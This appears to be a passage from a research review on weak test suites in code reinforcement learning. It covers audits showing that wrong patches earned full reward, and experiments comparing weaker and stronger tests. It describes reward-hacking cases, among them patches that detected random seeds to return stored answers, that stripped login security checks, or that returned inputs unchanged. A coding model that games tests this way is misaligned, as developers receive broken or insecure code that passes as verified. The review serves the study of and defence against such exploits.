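Public training data contains wrong code that passed its tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, checked patches that researchers had used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding agent, and had kept because they passed their tests. Rajan compared 873 patches that differed from the reference fix with that fix by running both on the same inputs. For 19.4% of the patches, the results differed on a case that the task described. Many of the differences were harmless, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong. Across two model reviews, the share was 6.4% when both had to judge a patch wrong and 10.5% when either was enough. No person labelled the cases.

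One of the wrong patches detected the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers. Another removed security checks from a login service. In this case the model learned by imitating accepted attempts instead of through reinforcement learning, but the tests still determined which attempts it imitated.

Liu and colleagues searched 17,861 tasks for ones whose tests could accept a wrong patch. All of the tasks had passed the usual check, which requires the tests to fail on the original code and pass on the reference fix. For 5,351 of them (30%), a model could write a plausible wrong patch that earned full reward.

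One of these tasks was to repair a function in Pillow, a Python image library, that crashed when asked to invert a black-and-white image. The reward depended on one test, which called the function but didn't check the result, so a patch that returned the image unchanged passed.

### Training on weaker and stronger tests

The best way to measure the effect of weak tests is to train the same model on the same tasks with two test suites, then compare the results on other tasks. Liu and colleagues did this with 4,889 of the tasks that had weak tests. An agent wrote stronger tests based on the task description and the project's established behaviour, and software confirmed that the reference fix passed them and the original code failed.

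They then trained Qwen3.5-4B once with each set. With the stronger tests, it solved 59.1% of their SWE-bench Verified problems after 200 training steps. With the original tests, its best score in 350 steps was 55.5%. But on the training tasks, scores were higher with the original tests, probably in part because those tests passed some wrong patches. By step 250, the model passed in all eight attempts on 40.9% of the training tasks with the original tests and 29.0% with the stronger ones.

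Filtering tasks for quality, by contrast, raised training scores. Liu and colleagues compared 7,500 tasks that had passed their quality checks with 7,500 that had mostly failed them. The model mastered 35.3% of the first set and 23.8% of the second, and training on the first set also led to higher benchmark scores at all five points they compared. Better training data can raise or lower the training score, so a developer needs held-out tasks to tell whether a change helped. Most of these comparisons used a single run for each condition, so chance could explain some of the differences.

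Other experiments found smaller gains:

- Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, wrote tests aimed at programs that were nearly correct. After training on them, Qwen3-32B scored 67.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.4% after training on the problems' existing tests. Training on tests from two other generation methods gave scores within half a point of the 65.4%, which suggests that new tests help only if they catch mistakes the model makes.
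- *ExecCritic* (2026) compared training on feedback from model-written tests with training on feedback from the benchmark's real tests. After revising their patches, the resulting models solved 70.9% and 72.6% of SWE-bench Verified problems, respectively.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found almost no gain from training with more tests. Zhang trained a small Qwen model on 250 short Python problems, using either the original tests (about three per problem) or a separate set of about 105 per problem. Zhang fixed the main analysis in advance and ran each condition five times. After 400 steps, the model trained on the larger set scored 0.20 points higher on held-out problems, and the analysis ruled out a gap of 1.5 points or more.

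Zhang audited all 2,821 programs that were rewarded for passing the original tests but failed the larger set, and found that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed because of faults in the larger set or technical reasons such as time limits. In about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every program that passed the original tests failed the larger set, so the update reinforced only those programs.

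But the share of such programs didn't grow during training. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistakes, and Zhang found no sign that training had taught it to exploit the tests. The share didn't grow for two other small models either, even after 800 steps, though the result for one was too imprecise to rule out a modest rise.

These results are compatible with those from *Arctic-SWE*. Every task in that comparison had tests known to accept a wrong patch, while about two thirds of Zhang's problems had no detected weakness. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions, so they had few ways to take shortcuts. They also improved by only 2 to 3 points on similar held-out problems under either set of tests, so any difference between the two was likely to be small. The experiment shows that weak tests can be harmless in training, but it provides little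 evidence about agents that can search a project's history or edit its files.

### Whether a fixed validator can last

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that no fixed reward can remain effective as models improve. It argues that tests only approximate what people want, and that a stronger model finds more ways to pass them without doing the task. Developers must therefore keep improving the validator as the model learns.

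Large training runs need repairs along the way. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of its training tasks before the run, then 305 fixes across 114 collections of task code during it. One public collection had returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and another had left the real fix in the project's history. These faults existed before training began, so the fixes show that the first audit was incomplete, but they don't show that good tests became less effective during training.

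A fixed validator can remain useful for at least a few hundred training steps. Liu and colleagues kept the tests unchanged in their experiments with stronger tests, and the model trained on the stronger set stayed ahead throughout. But the runs were short and the models small, so the results don't show whether the same tests would remain useful for training a much stronger model. A fixed validator can also remain useful on tasks where a formal rule covers everything that matters, such as the Countdown number puzzle.

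A falling benchmark score also doesn't prove that a model has started gaming its tests. In a longer run by Liu and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model lost 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified after its peak while its training reward barely changed. The training software had stopped giving the model tasks it had mastered, on the assumption that it could still solve them. When the researchers retested the model on a sample of those tasks, its average score had dropped from about 95% to 85%. The model had forgotten some of what it had learned, and stronger tests wouldn't have prevented that.

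Developers may not need an accurate validator at every training step. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty validator with an accurate one. When the fault had only stopped the model from improving, using the accurate validator every ten steps removed most of the harm. When the fault had made performance collapse, they had to use it every second step. The models usually kept the habit that triggered false acceptance, such as writing "Certainly", but also learned to give the right answer.
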